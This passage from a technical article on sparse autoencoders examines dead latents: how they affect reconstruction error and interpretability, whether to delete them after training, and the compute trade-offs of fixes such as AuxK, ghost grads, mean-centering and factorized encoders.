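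| Model and layer | Dead without AuxK | Predicted extra error | Measured extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 7 | 79% | 19% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 49% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 47% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 58% | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 50% | 8% | 7% |

The formula overestimates the damage in every case, by nearly a factor of two in the first two rows. Its estimates are still surprisingly close, given that it comes from another model and another kind of activation. One likely reason it overestimates is that the surviving latents in an unprotected autoencoder are better than average. If that also holds for Claude 3 Sonnet, the 65% dead fraction raised the total error by somewhat less than 6%.

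The assumption can also fail badly in the other direction, making the formula underestimate the error, when the surviving latents resemble one another. On synthetic data with a very large mean offset, Simon and colleagues found that mean-centering reduced the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten. The formula can't explain a change this large at any dead fraction, since it predicts that the first term only doubles when 99% of latents are dead. With a large offset, the latents that survive are those that point towards the mean, so they are a poor sample of the directions the dictionary needs.

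Reconstruction error also doesn't fully measure what a dictionary loses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest autoencoder, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The damage looks much smaller on a more common measure, which compares it with the effect of setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the performance.

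Lower error does not guarantee better latents either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every input perfectly with one latent each and tell us nothing about the structure of the inputs. Most users care how many concepts have their own latent. Simon and colleagues warn that if 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, it can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and the surviving latents may have to combine several. The drop in concepts represented can be much larger than the rise in error. On the protein model ESM3, an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and mean-centering found more known concepts than one with 8,192 latents and no centering.

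### Deleting dead latents after training

Researchers can avoid much of the waste after training by deleting dead latents. With ReLU and JumpReLU, each latent's value depends only on its own pre-activation, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. With TopK, a latent that never ranked among the $k$ largest on a dataset never took another latent's place there. In both cases, deleting latents that were dead on a dataset leaves the output on that dataset exactly the same.

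For the 34-million-latent dictionary, still assuming a width of 4,096, deleting the dead latents would shrink the weights from 550 GB to 192 GB, so they would fit on three 80 GB GPUs instead of seven. The encoder would need 96 billion operations per token instead of 275 billion. These savings would matter most if the autoencoder ran on every token that a deployed model processes, since it could soon handle more tokens than the training run did.

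Deleting dead latents renumbers the rest, which is a minor nuisance. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary is number 31,164,353, but fewer latents than that would remain after deletion. Anyone who prunes a published dictionary should therefore keep a list of the original numbers.

Skipping silent latents is a reversible alternative. *SAE++* (2026) trains a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one, to group visual concepts into broader ones. At each step, it uses only the directions of latents that fired at least once in the current batch. This avoids computation on dead latents and includes them again if they start firing later.

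Deleting the dead latents leaves a dictionary of 12 million latents that takes less computation to use than the original. It does not recover the computation already spent, improve the reconstruction, or add the concepts that the dead latents failed to learn.

### When a deleted latent would have fired

Deleting silent latents is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged only on the data used to identify them. If each of the 21.8 million silent latents fired on average once in 100 million tokens, each would have a 90% chance of staying silent over 10 million tokens, so the usual count would label most of them dead. Together, they would still fire about once every five tokens.

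This is easy to check before deleting anything. Engineers can run the full autoencoder on fresh text, count how often any of the latents marked for deletion fire, and measure how much the error rises without them. The test data should cover the languages and subjects on which people will use the dictionary.

New kinds of input make dead latents harder to count. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, but latents such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge also fire on relevant images. A latent that never fires on text could also fire on an image, and a count based on text would wrongly label it dead.

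*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains why a latent's silence on familiar data is weak evidence that it will stay silent on unfamiliar data. Training adjusts a latent only on the inputs it sees, so it doesn't determine where the latent should fire on other inputs. In one experiment, the autoencoder's training data excluded images of tench, a kind of fish. The best combination of latents could still detect tench with an F1 score of 0.80, and the error on the nine remaining classes hardly changed.

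That experiment shows that unfamiliar inputs can make useful combinations of latents fire, though it does not test dead latents. Whether a silent latent would be useful depends on its history. One that learned a rare concept but did not fire during the count is worth keeping. One that has been dead since the first step still has random decoder weights, unless an auxiliary loss has trained them, and would probably add noise if it ever fired. A record of how often each latent fired during training would help to tell the two apart, but the usual count covers only the end of training.

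### What the fixes cost

Most of the preventive fixes add almost no computation. Tied initialization, mean-centering and Active Subspace Initialization need only a little before training starts. Simon and colleagues also found that the dead fraction stayed low with centering across the learning rates they tried, but varied widely without it. Centering could therefore save trial runs, which may matter more than the computation in any single run.

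Resampling also takes little compute, and its main drawback is that it disrupts training. The original procedure evaluated the loss on 819,200 inputs four times, which in total is 0.04% of the 8.2 billion activations in the training run.

AuxK adds about 10% to every step and ghost grads about 100%, so they are worthwhile only if enough latents would otherwise be dead. If a fix adds a fraction $c$ to the computation and revives every dead latent, it lowers the cost per live latent when the dead fraction $d$ without the fix satisfies

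$$d > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 9% for AuxK and 50% for ghost grads. At a dead fraction of 65%, each live latent takes 2.9 times as much compute as it would in a fully live dictionary. If AuxK reduced the dead fraction to 7%, as in OpenAI's largest run, the factor would fall to about 1.2. AuxK does not always work this well, especially on activations with a large mean offset. For those, centering reduces the dead fraction far more and takes less compute.

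Another approach is to reduce the computation each latent uses, whether or not it is dead. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the dictionary into smaller autoencoders called experts and sends each token to only one of them, so the encoder computes pre-activations for that expert alone. With the same training compute, these autoencoders reached a lower reconstruction error than ordinary TopK ones. Dead latents still take up memory, but they use encoder computation only when a token goes to their expert.

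Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, instead build latents from shared parts. In one of their setups, the encoder computes two groups of four values and combines every value in one group with every value in the other. This gives 16 latents for the price of eight dot products. If the two values are $u$ and $v$, the latent's value before the TopK selection is

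$$z = \sqrt{uv} \quad \text{if } u > 0 \text{ and } v > 0, \qquad \text{otherwise } z = 0$$

They cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while reducing explained variance by less than 1%. But the shared parts could create a new way for latents to die. If one of the eight values is never positive, all four latents that use it are dead.

### What a revived latent is worth

The comparison of resource use so far treats all live latents as equally valuable. If the latents AuxK revives add little to the reconstruction, as *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* concludes, AuxK would not be worth the resources it uses.

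That is too pessimistic at 32,768 latents. In the five attention-output comparisons, AuxK achieved 71% to 98% of the error reduction that subspace initialization did. Some of the remaining gap is probably unrelated to revival, since subspace initialization also gives a better start to latents that would have survived anyway. The argument is stronger for the largest dictionaries in the paper.

Even poor revived latents can justify the price of AuxK when most of the dictionary would otherwise be dead. Let $v$ be the value of a revived latent relative to one that never died. Reviving all the dead latents raises the effective size of the dictionary from $1-d$ to $1-d+vd$, as a fraction of $n$. For an added cost $c$, this is worthwhile if

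$$v > \frac{c\,(1-d)}{d}$$

When 65% of latents are dead, the minimum $v$ is about 5% for AuxK and 54% for ghost grads. When 15% are dead, the minimum for AuxK rises to 57%. The quality of revived latents therefore matters most when relatively few latents are dead.

When almost no latents are dead, reviving them has no visible benefit. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that neither resampling nor ghost grads had improved its loss. Less than 1% of its latents were dead by then, so OpenAI's formula predicts that reviving them would reduce even the part of the error that depends on dictionary size by less than 0.2%. Anthropic was looking for changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%. It thought that resampling "low value" latents, which fire but contribute little, might still help.
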